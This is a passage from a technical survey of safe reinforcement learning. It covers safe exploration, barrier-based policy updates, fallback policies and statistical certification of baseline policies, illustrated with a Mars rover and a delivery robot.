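SafeMDP extends the safe set efficiently by measuring only at places where a favourable result could certify new ones. It picks the most uncertain of these, takes the shortest safe path there, measures and updates its predictions. With probability at least 1 − δ, it never visits an unsafe place and, after a finite number of measurements, has found every place it can certify by knowing the safety values to within a chosen accuracy ε. The guarantee does not cover regret, because the algorithm has no reward to maximise.

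### The rover experiment

Turchetta and colleagues tested SafeMDP on a height map of a 120 by 70 metre area of Mars. The area contained a hill too steep for the rover to climb and a crater that it could enter but not leave. Every method ran for 525 iterations or until its first unsafe action.

| Method | Result |
| --- | --- |
| SafeMDP | Explored over 80% of the safely reachable area |
| Without the return condition | Soon got stuck with no safe path to its next target |
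| Without the slope condition | Crossed the edge of the crater and then took an unsafe action |
| Random moves | Took an unsafe action after some exploration |
| Without targeting places that could extend the safe set | Stayed safe but explored only a small part |

The comparison supports checking both the next move and the way back. It is weaker evidence for the formal guarantee, because the rover used error ranges of about 1.4 standard deviations, while the theorem's formula would require hundreds of standard deviations with δ = 0.05. Turchetta and colleagues chose the narrower range to make each iteration safe on its own, without a joint guarantee for the whole run. They also tuned the model's settings for this terrain and decided which moves were safe directly from the Gaussian process's predictions, without using the limit L. The 25° limit left a margin, since the real rover can climb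 30°.

### Exploring only where the task requires it

SafeMDP is designed to map the whole safe region, even if the rover only needs to reach one rock. *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2019) introduces GoOSE, in which a second algorithm proposes targets. This algorithm need not be safe, but it may choose only places that could still be safe under optimistic estimates. GoOSE visits a target at once if it is in the safe set. Otherwise, it takes measurements that help to determine whether the target is safe. If it cannot establish this, the second algorithm proposes another target.

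GoOSE also expands the safe set faster. In a chain of m places where each one can be certified safe from the one before, SafeMDP adds one place per iteration, so it needs m − 1 iterations. GoOSE repeats the prediction and return tests until nothing changes, so it adds the whole chain in one iteration. In the experiments of Turchetta and colleagues, GoOSE needed much less data than earlier methods. It still assumes that the learner knows exactly where each move leads.

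A real rover can skid, so its moves may have random outcomes. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to such moves when their probabilities are known. The learner must be able to reach a new place and return from it without entering an unsafe place or one with no way back, whatever the random outcomes. If driving from cell 2 to cell 3 could overshoot into cell 4, the rover would have to avoid cell 3 as well. Shinde and colleagues relax the method for continuous spaces to reduce computation, and they demonstrate it on a robot arm that handles unfamiliar objects.

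Schiffer and Janson (2025), in *Foundations of Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, consider only one-dimensional linear systems, where the learner doesn't know how the system responds to control. Their algorithm keeps the state in a safe region with high probability, and its regret over T steps is of order √T, up to logarithmic factors. When the safety constraint affects the best controller, the learner can learn faster than it could without the constraint, because the controllers it compares are then non-linear.

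A safety limit at each step can also make learning easier in finite problems. Zuo and colleagues point out that ruling out unsafe actions may also rule out the most unpredictable outcomes. If every safe policy has a deterministic return, their algorithm's regret grows only as a power of log K in any fixed problem. But the algorithm does not know a safe policy in advance, so it bounds the total violation instead of preventing violations. The algorithm in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Instantaneous Constraints* (2023) also allows violations, deliberately exploring aggressively at first so that most later episodes are safer. Its total violation grows like √K, which may be tolerable when each violation is a small overrun, but not when one could be as serious as a fall down a stairwell.

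## Continuous control with neural networks and a fallback policy

A robot arm's joint angles and motor torques vary continuously, so a learner may never visit exactly the same state twice. Visit counts then provide almost no information, and the linear program would need infinitely many unknowns. In such problems the policy is usually a neural network, whose parameters θ determine the probability of each action. Expected cost is still linear in the occupancy measure but not in θ, so a linear program cannot find the best network that keeps expected cost within the limit.

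Learners instead improve the network through many small changes. Each change produces a new policy, and a safe learner must establish that the new policy's expected cost is within τ before running it. Most of the methods below discount later steps, so C and R are discounted totals.

### Small steps inside the limit

Ni and Kamgarpour (2023), in *A safe exploration approach to constrained Markov decision processes*, build the limit into the objective. With a single limit, their learner maximises

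B(θ) = R(θ) + η · log(τ − C(θ)),

where η is a small positive weight. The logarithm acts as a barrier because it falls towards minus infinity as the slack τ − C(θ) approaches zero. The learner changes θ in the direction that raises B fastest, which is the gradient

∇R(θ) − η · ∇C(θ) / (τ − C(θ)).

With η = 0.01, the cost gradient has a weight of 0.1 when the slack is 0.1 and 10 when the slack is 0.001, so reducing cost takes priority over earning reward close to the limit.

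If the delivery robot takes the lobby with probability p, the objective is 4 + 4p + η · log(0.1 − 0.4p). It is largest when the slack, 0.1 − 0.4p, equals 0.1η, which gives a reward of 5 − η. With η = 0.01, the robot ends up 0.001 collisions below the limit and earns 0.01 points less per round than it would at the limit.

The barrier doesn't make the learner safe by itself, since a large step could jump over it. Ni and Kamgarpour therefore limit the distance that θ may move in one update to

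α / (√(Mα) + 2b).

Here α is a lower confidence bound on the slack, b is an upper bound on how fast the cost changes in the direction of the step, and M bounds how fast that rate changes. A step of length s raises the cost by at most bs + Ms²/2. For the longest permitted step, this is at most α/2, so one update uses at most half of the remaining slack. If b and M are both 1, the longest step is 0.043 when α is 0.1 and 0.0005 when α is 0.001. A second cap keeps the step short enough that the gradient of B changes little.

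The learner has no model of the environment, so it runs the current policy for a batch of episodes and estimates the slack and the gradients from the results. Near the limit this takes a lot of data, because the gradient formula divides by the slack. When the slack halves, the learner needs 16 times as many episodes for the same accuracy.

To end within about ε of the best policy, the learner sets η = ε. It then needs about 1/ε⁴ episodes per update and 1/ε² updates, or 1/ε⁶ episodes in total, ignoring logarithms and constants. Halving ε multiplies the total by 64. A comparable algorithm that only keeps the average violation at zero needs about 1/ε⁴ episodes in total. Ni and Kamgarpour attribute the difference to safe exploration, but leave open whether a better algorithm or analysis could reduce it.

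With high probability, every policy the learner plays satisfies the limit under three assumptions:

- The learner starts from a known policy with slack.
- The logarithm of each action's probability has bounded first and second derivatives in θ.
- Wherever the policy is close to one or more limits, some change of θ moves it away from all of them at no less than a fixed rate.

The third assumption is hard to check for a neural network. Without it, the policy could come within about e^(−1/η) of the limit. For η = 0.01, this slack is about 10⁻⁴³, far too small to measure. The result on reward also requires the policy to stay random enough to keep exploring and the network to be flexible enough to come close to the best policy.

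The other constants are also large. With one limit, the bound on the number of samples grows with the 22nd power of the effective episode length. For an effective length of 100 steps, that factor is 10⁴⁴.

A randomly initialised network does not meet the assumption that the starting policy is safe. *Constrained Policy Optimization via Sampling-Based Weight-Space Projection* (2025) keeps a certified safe controller fixed and adds a network's output to it. The network initially outputs zero, so the first policy is exactly the safe controller, and training adjusts the policy from there.

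Ni and Kamgarpour tested their algorithm, LB-SGD, on a grid of 36 cells with four actions, where the learner had to reach a goal while limiting its time in two forbidden strips. The policy was a softmax table (one adjustable score per state and action), so the test did not involve a neural network or continuous actions. They compared LB-SGD with IPO, which uses the same barrier with a fixed step size, and with RPG-PD, which adjusts a penalty weight on cost. In plots summarising ten runs, all three stayed within both limits, but IPO and RPG-PD needed hand-tuned step sizes to do so.

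After 4,000 updates, LB-SGD was about 0.02 from the limit and RPG-PD about 0.5. LB-SGD's cautious steps slowed its learning, so IPO learned faster and came closer to the best return. LB-SGD used 3,000 episodes per update, or 12 million in total. Ni and Kamgarpour acknowledge that even with this many episodes, estimation errors occasionally produce a policy outside the limit. When this happens, their code returns to an earlier policy, collects more data and takes a smaller step.

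*Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) applies the same barrier when the learner receives human feedback instead of an explicit reward signal.

### Exploring where the model is uncertain

A learner that follows the gradient of B improves on what its current policy already does. If the only reward is at a distant goal that the policy never reaches, the gradient contains no information about where the goal is. *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) adds exploration. Its learner fits a model of how each action changes the state and deliberately visits states where the model is uncertain.

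In the theoretical version, the model is a Gaussian process, and the learner treats every environment within its error ranges as possible. A policy's pessimistic cost, P(π), is its highest expected cost in any of these environments. The learner begins with a seed of policies known to be within the limit, and adds a policy π to this safe set if some policy π′ already in it satisfies

P(π′) + D(π, π′) ≤ τ.

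D bounds how much the two policies' costs can differ, given how different their actions are. If τ = 25 and P(π′) = 18, the learner can add every policy within a distance of 7. Once more data have reduced P(π′) to 12, the permitted distance grows to 13. The rover uses the same method to certify places near a safe place. A seed policy exactly on the limit satisfies the formal assumption, but the set cannot grow from it because the permitted distance is zero.

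For a fixed number of episodes, the learner ignores reward and plays the policy in the safe set with the highest total model uncertainty along its trajectory. After that, it maximises reward within the enlarged set. As and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every episode's expected cost is within τ and the final policy is within ε of the best one the set can reach. The learner may never find the best permitted policy if no chain of similar safe policies leads to it. The bound on the length of the exploration stage grows at least as fast as T⁶, where T is the number of steps per episode. The theorem does not limit how much reward the learner loses during that stage.

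The first experiments by As and colleagues used Gaussian-process models on two standard problems, swinging a pendulum upright and doing the same with a pole attached to a moving cart. ActSafe incurred no safety cost over ten exploratory episodes. A version that planned with only the mean prediction did, and so did OPAX, a method that seeks out uncertainty without a safety limit. ActSafe's final return was lower than theirs.

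For control from camera images, an ensemble replaced the Gaussian process. An ensemble is a group of neural networks trained separately on the same prediction task, and their disagreement serves as the uncertainty. The learner adds λ times this disagreement to the predicted cost and uses the log-barrier method to choose a policy within the limit.

The neural version starts without a safe policy. The learner collects data for the first 200,000 steps, or 200 episodes, and violations during this period do not count. The period is comparable, according to As and colleagues, to an initial phase under supervision. It takes up only 4% of the full 5 million steps, but it is the hardest part for a robot that has to be safe from its first episode.

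They then ran three tasks from the Safety-Gym benchmark, in which a simulated robot moves to a goal, presses a button or pushes a box. The cost limit was 25 per 1,000-step episode. The plots summarise ten runs.

| Method compared with ActSafe | Result |
| --- | --- |
| LAMBDA, an earlier model-based learner | Slightly higher return, much higher cost |
| BSRP-Lag, another model-based learner | Generally worse on cost and return |
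| CPO, a standard method without a model | More violations |

ActSafe greatly reduced violations but did not always eliminate them. It broke the limit once in another set of tasks, where rewards were rarer. When As and colleagues replaced the barrier with a penalty method, the learner broke the limit during training despite the same warm-up, so safety depends on the choice of planner as well as on the model.

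Another experiment is closer to starting from a policy informed by prior knowledge. The learner trained for 300,000 steps in one simulation and then moved to a second with different motors and floor damping. Across five runs, it did not always transfer safely without the barrier and the pessimism about cost.

The safety limit sometimes made exploration faster. On a cart-pole task with a rare reward, OPAX had not explored enough after a million steps but succeeded with 1.25 million. ActSafe needed only a million, because the limit left it a smaller region to explore.

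### Handing over to a prior policy during an episode

ActSafe has to approve a whole policy before the episode starts. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, let the learner try a policy that may be unsafe and replace its actions when necessary. Their algorithm, SOOPER, has a conservative policy from a simulator or from earlier data, called the prior policy, which plays the part of the baseline. At each step, the learner takes the new policy's proposed action if

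cost so far + cautious estimate of future cost < τ,

where the estimate assumes that the prior policy takes over after that action. Otherwise, the prior policy chooses the action. Suppose the limit is 25, the episode has cost 15 so far, and the estimate is 8. The total is 23, so the learner takes the proposed action. If the cost so far later reaches 18 and the estimate is still 8, the total is 26 and the prior policy takes over. StepMix used the opposite order, with the baseline at the start of an episode and the new policy at the end.

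The learner makes a cautious cost estimate by predicting the cost with its mean model and adding λ times the model's uncertainty at every step. Wendl and colleagues derive a value of λ that makes this estimate an upper bound. They state that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected cost of every episode is at most τ.

As written, the test can break this guarantee when outcomes are random, even if the model is exact. Suppose the limit is 1, and a manoeuvre leads with equal probability to a bad state, where following the prior policy adds a cost of 1.9, or to a good state, where it adds none. The average is 0.95, so the manoeuvre passes. If the learner reaches the good state, the test then permits another action with a cost of 0.99. The expected cost of the episode is therefore (1.9 + 0.99)/2 = 1.445, well above the limit, because the manoeuvre was approved on the basis of zero cost after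 the good outcome, and the test later allowed more.

A different test would avoid this. The learner could keep a running total of the cost each proposed action adds relative to following the prior policy from that state, and stop taking proposed actions before the total exceeds the prior policy's slack, ξ. The expected cost would then be at most c₀ + ξ, which equals τ.

The learner improves the new policy in its own model, where a simulated episode ends as soon as the prior policy would take over. The new policy then receives a conservative estimate of the return that the prior policy would earn from there, so it learns to avoid the handover only if it can earn more by continuing itself. When Wendl and colleagues removed these early endings, the learner kept proposing actions with high constraint costs in the cart-pole and race-car tasks, because its training no longer accounted for the prior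 policy replacing them.

SOOPER uses a bonus for model uncertainty to encourage exploration while it pursues reward, so it needs no separate stage that ignores reward. This allows a bound of order Γ^(7/2) · √K on regret over all K episodes, where Γ measures how much information the episodes can provide about the environment. The bound grows more slowly than K only if Γ grows more slowly than about K^(1/7), which holds for very smooth dynamics. The bound also assumes that the best policy's cost is strictly below τ.

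### Tests of SOOPER and other fallback methods

Wendl and colleagues trained prior policies in altered simulations, then continued learning in the correct ones. The five tasks included cart-pole, walking and driving a race car, with five runs each. They compared SOOPER with SAILR, an earlier fallback method, and with CRPO and a primal-dual method, which do not guarantee safety during learning. All four methods started from the same prior policy.

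SOOPER's highest measured cost stayed within the limit on every task. Its return was comparable to or better than that of every other method that met the limit. Each cost measurement was an average over 128 episodes, so single episodes could have exceeded the limit.

SOOPER also trained a real remote-controlled car to reach a goal behind three tyres. Over five runs, it roughly doubled the prior policy's return, and the reported average cost stayed within the limit throughout.

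The prior policy was useful both as a fallback and as a starting point for learning. Wendl and colleagues tested a navigation task with a smaller goal than the one used to train the prior. When they trained the new policy from scratch and used the prior only as a fallback, the new policy did not succeed within its 200 episodes. It succeeded when it also started as a copy of the prior. When it started as a copy but the fallback only braked, learning was safe but slower.

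An abrupt handover between policies can also make the robot's behaviour jump and make the training data harder to learn from. In *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, Cao, Zhao and Hovakimyan (2026) blend the two behaviours gradually as risk rises. They tested the method on a physical cart-pole. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) restricts each control input so that a fixed backup policy could still bring the system to a safe region.

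Using the fallback more often does not always lower the return. *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (2026) combines an already trained policy with a fallback that reliably reaches the goal. The table gives results for a partly trained pendulum policy, where a return closer to zero is better.

| Policy | Actions from the fallback | Episodes that reach the goal | Average return |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
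| Trained policy alone | 0% | 0% | −703 |
| "Balanced" combination | 56% | 94% | −482 |
| "Guarded" combination | 85% | 100% | −258 |
| Fallback alone | 100% | 100% | −373 |

The guarded combination earned more reward than either policy alone. When the trained policy was worse, the combination earned about as much as the fallback, so a designer needs to know how good the trained policy is to choose the right share of fallback actions.

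All these methods depend on a fallback that works from wherever the new policy leaves the system. In *Failure-Aware RL* (2026), a recovery policy takes control of a robot during a manipulation task when the predicted cost of the proposed action exceeds a threshold. *RECREG* (2026) trains its backup policy at the same time as the task policy. Its safety theorem assumes that the backup is already safe from every starting state, but a backup that is still learning may not be.

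### Which results the proofs cover

| Method | Version in the safety proof | Version in the experiments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LB-SGD | Any sufficiently smooth policy, with a batch size set by the theorem | Softmax table, 3,000 episodes per update and a recovery routine |
| ActSafe with a Gaussian process | Exact worst-case cost over all plausible environments | Highest cost among sampled trajectories, with a penalty for exceeding the limit |
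| ActSafe with neural networks | None | Ensemble with a tuned λ, after a warm-up without a safety limit |
| SOOPER | Model whose error ranges contain the true environment | Neural ensemble that also learns the costs and rewards |

The proofs for ActSafe and SOOPER do not require a Gaussian process model and would also cover a neural network whose error ranges contained the true environment with probability at least 1 − δ. Nobody has shown this for the ensembles in these experiments. Networks trained on the same data can make the same mistake, particularly in places the robot has never visited. Their disagreement is then close to zero, so the learner adds almost nothing to the predicted cost where it should be most cautious.

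The neural version of ActSafe has a further gap, which As and colleagues acknowledge. The log-barrier planner's guarantee requires estimates of the cost and its gradient that are correct on average, and they cannot formally ensure this with a learned model. Ni and Kamgarpour's proof allows a small bias, but they estimate costs from episodes in the real environment, where more data and longer episodes reduce the error. ActSafe's planner uses episodes simulated with the learned model, and making these longer does not correct the model's errors.

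The experiments include too few runs to replace the missing proof. If each training run had a 45% chance of breaking the limit, five runs would still all stay within it about 5% of the time. Showing with 95% confidence that a run's chance of breaking the limit is below 5% would take 59 runs without a violation. Averages over runs make this harder to judge, since one run can exceed the limit while the average stays below it.

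## Where a strictly safe baseline comes from

A learner cannot find its first safe policy by safe trial and error, so the designer has to supply one. The table lists five possible sources. For each, it gives the evidence that the policy has slack and the assumption behind that evidence.

| Source | Evidence of slack | Assumption behind it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Controller already in service | Its recorded costs | Future runs resemble the recorded ones |
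| Hand-designed cautious policy | An argument that limits its cost | The designer has thought of every source of cost |
| Demonstrations | The demonstrator's recorded costs | The trained policy acts like the demonstrator |
| Simulator | Simulated cost plus an allowance for the simulator's errors | The allowance covers the real errors |
| Partly known dynamics | A calculated cost | The known part is correct and covers everything that affects cost |

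### Measuring the cost by running the policy

The most direct evidence is a record of the policy's own costs. Suppose n independent runs each cost between 0 and H. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, the true expected cost exceeds the measured average by more than ε with probability at most exp(−2nε²/H²). Setting this probability equal to δ gives

n = H² ln(1/δ) / (2ε²).

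With H = 10 and δ = 0.01, the designer needs 231 runs for ε = 1 and 23,026 for ε = 0.1. Even 23,026 runs are too few for the delivery robot. If its corridor rounds average 0.1 collisions, adding ε = 0.1 puts the upper bound exactly at the threshold of 0.2, so the test can't confirm any slack. Confirming a slack of 0.05, half the gap between the average and the threshold, requires ε = 0.05 and 92,104 rounds.

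Hoeffding's inequality needs this many because it allows for the most variable costs possible, such as rounds with either no collisions or ten. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, use a test that benefits from low variation. It works like a bet against the claim that the expected cost is at least m. With costs rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the bettor starts with a capital of 1, and each run multiplies it by

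1 + λ(m − Y),

where Y is the cost of the run and λ is a stake chosen beforehand. If the claim is true, the capital has no tendency to grow, and the probability that it ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. A capital of 100 therefore rejects the claim with 99% confidence.

To show that the corridor averages fewer than 0.15 collisions per round, the designer sets m to 0.015. With a stake of 0.51, a round without collisions raises the capital by 0.8%, and a round with one collision lowers it by 4.3%. About 90% of corridor rounds have no collisions, so the capital reaches 100 after about 1,900 rounds on average. Hoeffding's inequality requires 92,104 rounds. The designer can also check the capital after every round and stop as soon as it reaches 100. Checking Hoeffding's bound after every round in the same way would raise the failure probability above δ.

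Neither test makes the runs safe. Suppose the manager wants to certify the lobby route and starts with the 231 rounds for ε = 1. Those rounds cause about 116 collisions, while the threshold allows about 46. The manager learns that the route is unsafe only after people have been hit. Certification runs stay within the limit only if the candidate does, which is what they are meant to establish.

This method suits a controller that is already in service, because its runs would happen anyway. The designer still has to check that the records describe the controller acting alone. If a human operator corrected it during the recorded runs, the recorded costs reflect the operator's corrections too, and the controller may incur higher costs without them.

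### Cautious designs and demonstrations

A hand-designed policy can have known slack before its first run, as the parked robot does. That knowledge depends on how the designer defines cost. If people can trip over a parked robot and the manager counts this as a collision, parking no longer has zero cost. Inaction can also be dangerous in itself, as when a car stops on a motorway.

The costs recorded in demonstrations measure only the demonstrator's behavior, so they are limited evidence that a network trained to imitate it is safe. The network will sometimes choose a different action, and may then reach states that the demonstrations never covered.

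A simple calculation shows how much slack this can use up. Suppose that at each step, in the states the demonstrator visits, the imitator would choose a different action with probability at most η. The probability that it has departed from the demonstrator by step h is then at most hη. Each step costs at most 1, so over ten steps the departures add at most

(1 + 2 + … + 10) · η = 55η

to the expected cost. If the demonstrator's slack is 0.1 and η is 0.001, the imitator keeps a slack of at least 0.045. With η = 0.01, the possible increase is 0.55, and the demonstrations no longer show that the imitator is safe. The demonstrator's average must also include the failed attempts. A company that keeps only its best recordings will underestimate the cost.

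### Evaluating a policy from another policy's data

A designer can sometimes estimate how many collisions a new policy would cause without running it. Suppose the robot used to choose between the lobby and the corridor with equal probability. That policy causes 0.3 collisions per round, which is over the limit, but half of its recorded rounds went through the corridor. To estimate the collision rate of always taking the corridor, the designer gives those rounds a weight of 2 and the lobby rounds a weight of 0. The weighted average is ½ × 2 × 0.1 = 0.1 collisions per round. Records of an unsafe policy can therefore support a safe baseline without any new risk.

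Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, apply this method, importance weighting, to policies that make a choice at every step. The weight of a run is

w = Πₜ π_new(aₜ | sₜ) / π_old(aₜ | sₜ),

the product over all steps of how likely the new policy was to take each recorded action, relative to the old one. If the old policy sometimes takes every action that the new one might take, the average of w times the return equals the new policy's expected return. The same formula works for cost. It says nothing useful about actions that the old policy never takes, so records of a robot that always uses the corridor cannot certify the lobby.

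Over many steps, the weights become extremely uneven. Suppose the old policy chooses between two actions with equal probability at each step, and the new one takes the first action 90% of the time. After ten steps, the largest weight is 1.8¹⁰, or about 357, and only one run in 1,024 has it. The average squared weight is 1.64¹⁰, or about 141, so 10,000 recorded runs are about as informative as 71 runs of the new policy. After 20 steps, the average squared weight is almost 20,000. If the new policy took the first action only 60% of the time, the average squared weight would be about 1.5 after ten steps and 2.2 after 20. The method therefore works best for short episodes or small changes to the policy.

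Thomas and colleagues handle rare, very large weights by capping large weighted returns, using a bound from their companion paper, *High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (2015). Capping lowers the estimated return, so the lower bound remains valid. Applying the same cap to weighted costs would lower the estimated cost and could make an unsafe policy look safe. The designer can avoid this by treating H minus the cost as the return, because a lower bound on that quantity gives an upper bound on cost.

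Their procedure divides the data so that the safety test stays valid:

1. It uses one fifth of the recorded runs to search for a promising policy.
2. It uses the remaining four fifths to test only that policy.
3. It returns the policy if the lower bound on its return is high enough, and otherwise reports that it found no solution.

Testing many policies on the same runs would give each a chance to pass by luck. In the standard task of driving an underpowered car up a hill, the exact bound needed 900 runs to confirm an improvement. Restricting the search to policies close to the initial one reduced this to 400. An approximate bound needed as few as 50, but its stated confidence level is not guaranteed. With an allowed error rate of 5%, every version wrongly approved a policy in fewer than 0.6% of cases on this task and never on the other two, a small grid and an advertising problem built from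 a company's data.

The guarantee weakens if the designer repeats the procedure. The original paper bounded the total failure probability of k updates at 2δ, but Thomas (2017) corrected this to kδ in *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015*. With δ = 0.05, the bound reaches 100% after 20 updates.

### Keeping the baseline's choices where data are scarce

Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, avoid these products of weights by estimating a model of the environment from the recorded data. Their method, SPIBB, improves on the baseline only where the data are plentiful. If a state-action pair has fewer visits than a minimum set by the designer, the new policy copies the baseline's probability for that pair. In each state, it gives the remaining probability to the well-sampled action with the highest estimated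 value.

Suppose the baseline chooses actions A, B and C with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and the data contain few examples of C. SPIBB keeps C at 20% and gives the other 80% to the better of A and B. A variant may reduce C's probability if C's estimated value is poor, but may not increase it. The variant has no proof of safe improvement, although Laroche and colleagues found it even safer than SPIBB in experiments.

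Laroche and colleagues prove that, with the original version of SPIBB, the new policy's return is at most ζ below the baseline's with probability at least 1 − δ. ζ shrinks slowly as the minimum number of visits rises. With 20 states, two actions, a discount factor of 0.9, rewards of at most 1 per step and δ = 0.05, reducing ζ to 1 requires a minimum of about 6.8 million visits, ignoring the credit for estimated improvement. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) sets the minimum at 10 visits in its experiments. In the example above, that minimum makes ζ about 820, although no return can exceed 10. The practical case for SPIBB therefore comes from experiments. Laroche and colleagues repeated theirs on 100,000 randomly generated datasets and report better results than earlier methods, on average and in the worst runs.

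A higher return does not imply a lower cost. Suppose the robot's baseline takes the lobby in 10% of rounds, earning 4.4 points at an expected cost of 0.14. After enough rounds, both routes are well sampled, and SPIBB chooses the lobby every time because it earns more. The return rises to 8 points, as guaranteed, but the cost rises to 0.5, well over the limit. Copying the baseline's rare choices does not prevent this, because the cost comes from an action the data cover well.

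The designer could run SPIBB with the negative of the cost as the reward. The new policy's cost would exceed the baseline's by at most ζ, so the policy would be safe if the baseline's slack were greater than ζ. This might produce a baseline with more slack, but it would ignore the original reward. *Multi-Objective SPIBB* (Satija, Thomas, Pineau and Laroche, 2021) adds safety constraints to the method.

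### Calculating a safe policy from known dynamics

Engineers often understand what makes a machine unsafe without knowing everything about its task. The temperature of a robot arm's motor, for example, may depend on how much the arm has moved but not on where its target is. In *AlwaysSafe* (Simão, Jansen and Spaan, 2021), the designer supplies a small model of the part of the environment that affects safety, and the learner has to discover the rest.

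The small model may merge two states if every action has the same cost in both and the same probability of leading to each group of merged states. A policy that depends only on these groups then has exactly the same expected cost in the small model as in the real environment, so the designer can calculate that cost before the first run.

In an example from the paper, the first step leads to situation X with probability 90% and to Y with probability 10%. In both situations, action a has a cost of 1 and action b has a cost of 0. The reward is 1 for taking a in X or b in Y, and 0 otherwise. The limit on expected cost is 0.1. The small model merges X and Y, so its policy must be the same in both.

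| Policy | Probability of a in X | Probability of a in Y | Expected cost | Expected reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| From the small model | 10% | 10% | 0.1 | 0.18 |
| Best permitted policy | 11.1% | 0% | 0.1 | 0.20 |

The policy from the small model is safe, but it uses the whole limit and so has no slack. The designer can choose how much slack to leave by calculating the policy for a lower limit. With a limit of 0.05, the policy takes action a 5% of the time, earns 0.14 and has a slack of 0.05 relative to the original limit.

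AlwaysSafe also looks for better policies that use the full state. If the data are consistent with any probability of X between 80% and 100%, an optimistic learner may assume 80% and take action a there 12.5% of the time. The true cost would then be 0.1125, above the limit. The learner therefore calculates each new policy's highest cost across all environments consistent with the data. The simplest version uses the new policy if this cost is within the limit, and otherwise uses the small model's policy. Whenever a new policy fails this check, a second version lowers the limit used for planning and tries again. If planning becomes impossible, it uses the small model's policy.

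Simão and colleagues tested both versions in the environment from the example and in a three-state problem where the reward depends on the state but the cost does not. Neither version exceeded the limit on average over 100 runs. Only the second version reached the best permitted reward in both environments. The simplest version never stopped using the small model's policy in the example. When the researchers gave it 90% of the limit, it switched after about 500 episodes but still earned less than the best policy.

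In a third test, the learner had to walk past a cliff. Its position affected both cost and reward, so no states could be merged and the designer had to supply all the transition probabilities. AlwaysSafe never exceeded the cost limit, and it lost less reward than OptCMDP. OptCMDP, which also plans to stay within the limit but relies on optimistic estimates, exceeded it for hundreds of episodes.

These results depend on narrowed confidence intervals, which may help explain why *DOPE* later found that AlwaysSafe's regret grew linearly. The policy from the small model doesn't depend on confidence intervals, but that model must be exactly right. Simão and colleagues leave approximate models to future work. A designer can sometimes specify a motor's limits or the location of a staircase exactly, but the collision rate in a lobby depends on how people behave, so somebody has to measure it.

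### Policies trained in simulation

A policy's real cost may be higher than its cost in simulation, and Tangri and Calliess bound the difference. If an effective episode lasts ten steps, each step has a cost of at most 1 and both environments have the same starting states, the real cost can exceed the simulated cost by up to 90 times the average error in the next-state probabilities. With an average error of 1/900, a policy whose simulated cost is 0.1 below the limit could therefore have a real cost at the limit.

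Designers commonly train a policy across many simulations with different friction, mass or motor strength, a technique known as domain randomization. The average cost over these simulations can still be lower than the real cost. As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, add a penalty wherever the simulations disagree about what happens next:

training cost = simulated cost + λ × variance of the predicted next states.

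The learner must keep the total within the limit, so it avoids manoeuvres with uncertain outcomes. If λ is large enough and the real environment is close enough to the simulated ones, the penalty covers the simulators' errors and the policy is safe in reality. Simulators that share an error can all make the same wrong prediction, as can the neural networks in an ensemble.

Tests of SPiDR included runs on a remote-controlled race car and a four-legged Unitree Go1 robot. The researchers trained five policies per method in simulation, then ran each policy five times on the car or ten times on the robot. Ordinary domain randomization met the cost limit in simulation but far exceeded it on both machines, while SPiDR met it in both settings. SPiDR also earned more reward on the car, because the ordinary policy often overshot its target.

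These tests show that a policy that looks safe in simulation can be unsafe in reality, but they include too few runs to certify an individual policy. At 99% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality allows an error of 68% of the highest possible episode cost with five runs and 48% with ten.

*Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (2026) proposes adjusting the policy's level of risk during deployment. Learning without violations would still require evidence that the initial level was safe.

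Tangri and Calliess use real runs of a safe baseline to test a candidate trained in a simulator. Their method, Dejavu, weights each recorded cost by the policy's choices up to that step, then applies the betting test. It replaces the baseline with the candidate only if the upper bound on the candidate's cost is within the limit. If the simulator is poor, candidates are less likely to pass or need more data, but the test remains valid.

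The proof assumes that no weight exceeds a known cap. If some do, capping them understates the candidate's cost. A higher cap makes this less likely but requires more data. If the candidate has a slack of 0.1, an episode has ten steps and the cap is 10, the test needs at least 9,200 baseline runs on average at 99% confidence, ignoring discounting. The same formula would give about 900 runs if the designer could safely run the candidate itself.

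Dejavu also limits the total failure probability over an unlimited number of updates. In the simplest version, the first test gets half of the allowed probability, the second a sixth and the third a twelfth. These shares never add up to more than one. Dejavu saves data by passing on the share of a successful test and by reusing runs after a failed one.

Tangri and Calliess compared four methods over 20 training runs in each of three environments. All began with the same initial policy, which they certified from its own runs.

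| Method | Safety | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dejavu | Within its allowed failure rate | Highest of the safe methods |
| SPiDR | Safe after tuning its penalty for each environment | Lower than Dejavu |
| Method of Thomas and colleagues | Safe | Barely improved |
| CPO, trained directly in the target environment | Often exceeded the limit | Highest |

The "real" environments in this comparison were also simulations, which the researchers made less favourable than the training simulations. Dejavu had up to 10 million steps of data from these "real" environments, far more than most physical robots could collect.

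## What fails when the baseline is misspecified

The designer gives the learner a baseline policy and a stated cost, c′. If the policy's true cost c₀ is above c′, or even above τ, parts of the proofs no longer apply. Few researchers have studied this directly. *DOPE*, for example, compares baselines with different amounts of slack, but every baseline is safe and the learner knows its exact cost. The published formulas still show what each kind of error does.

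### An unsafe baseline

Suppose the building manager mistakes the lobby for the quiet route and names it as the baseline, stating its cost as 0.1. The lobby actually has 0.5 expected collisions per round, 0.3 over the threshold. Over a warm-up of 2,500 rounds, the excess adds up to 0.3 × 2,500 = 750 expected collisions, on top of the 500 that the limit allows.

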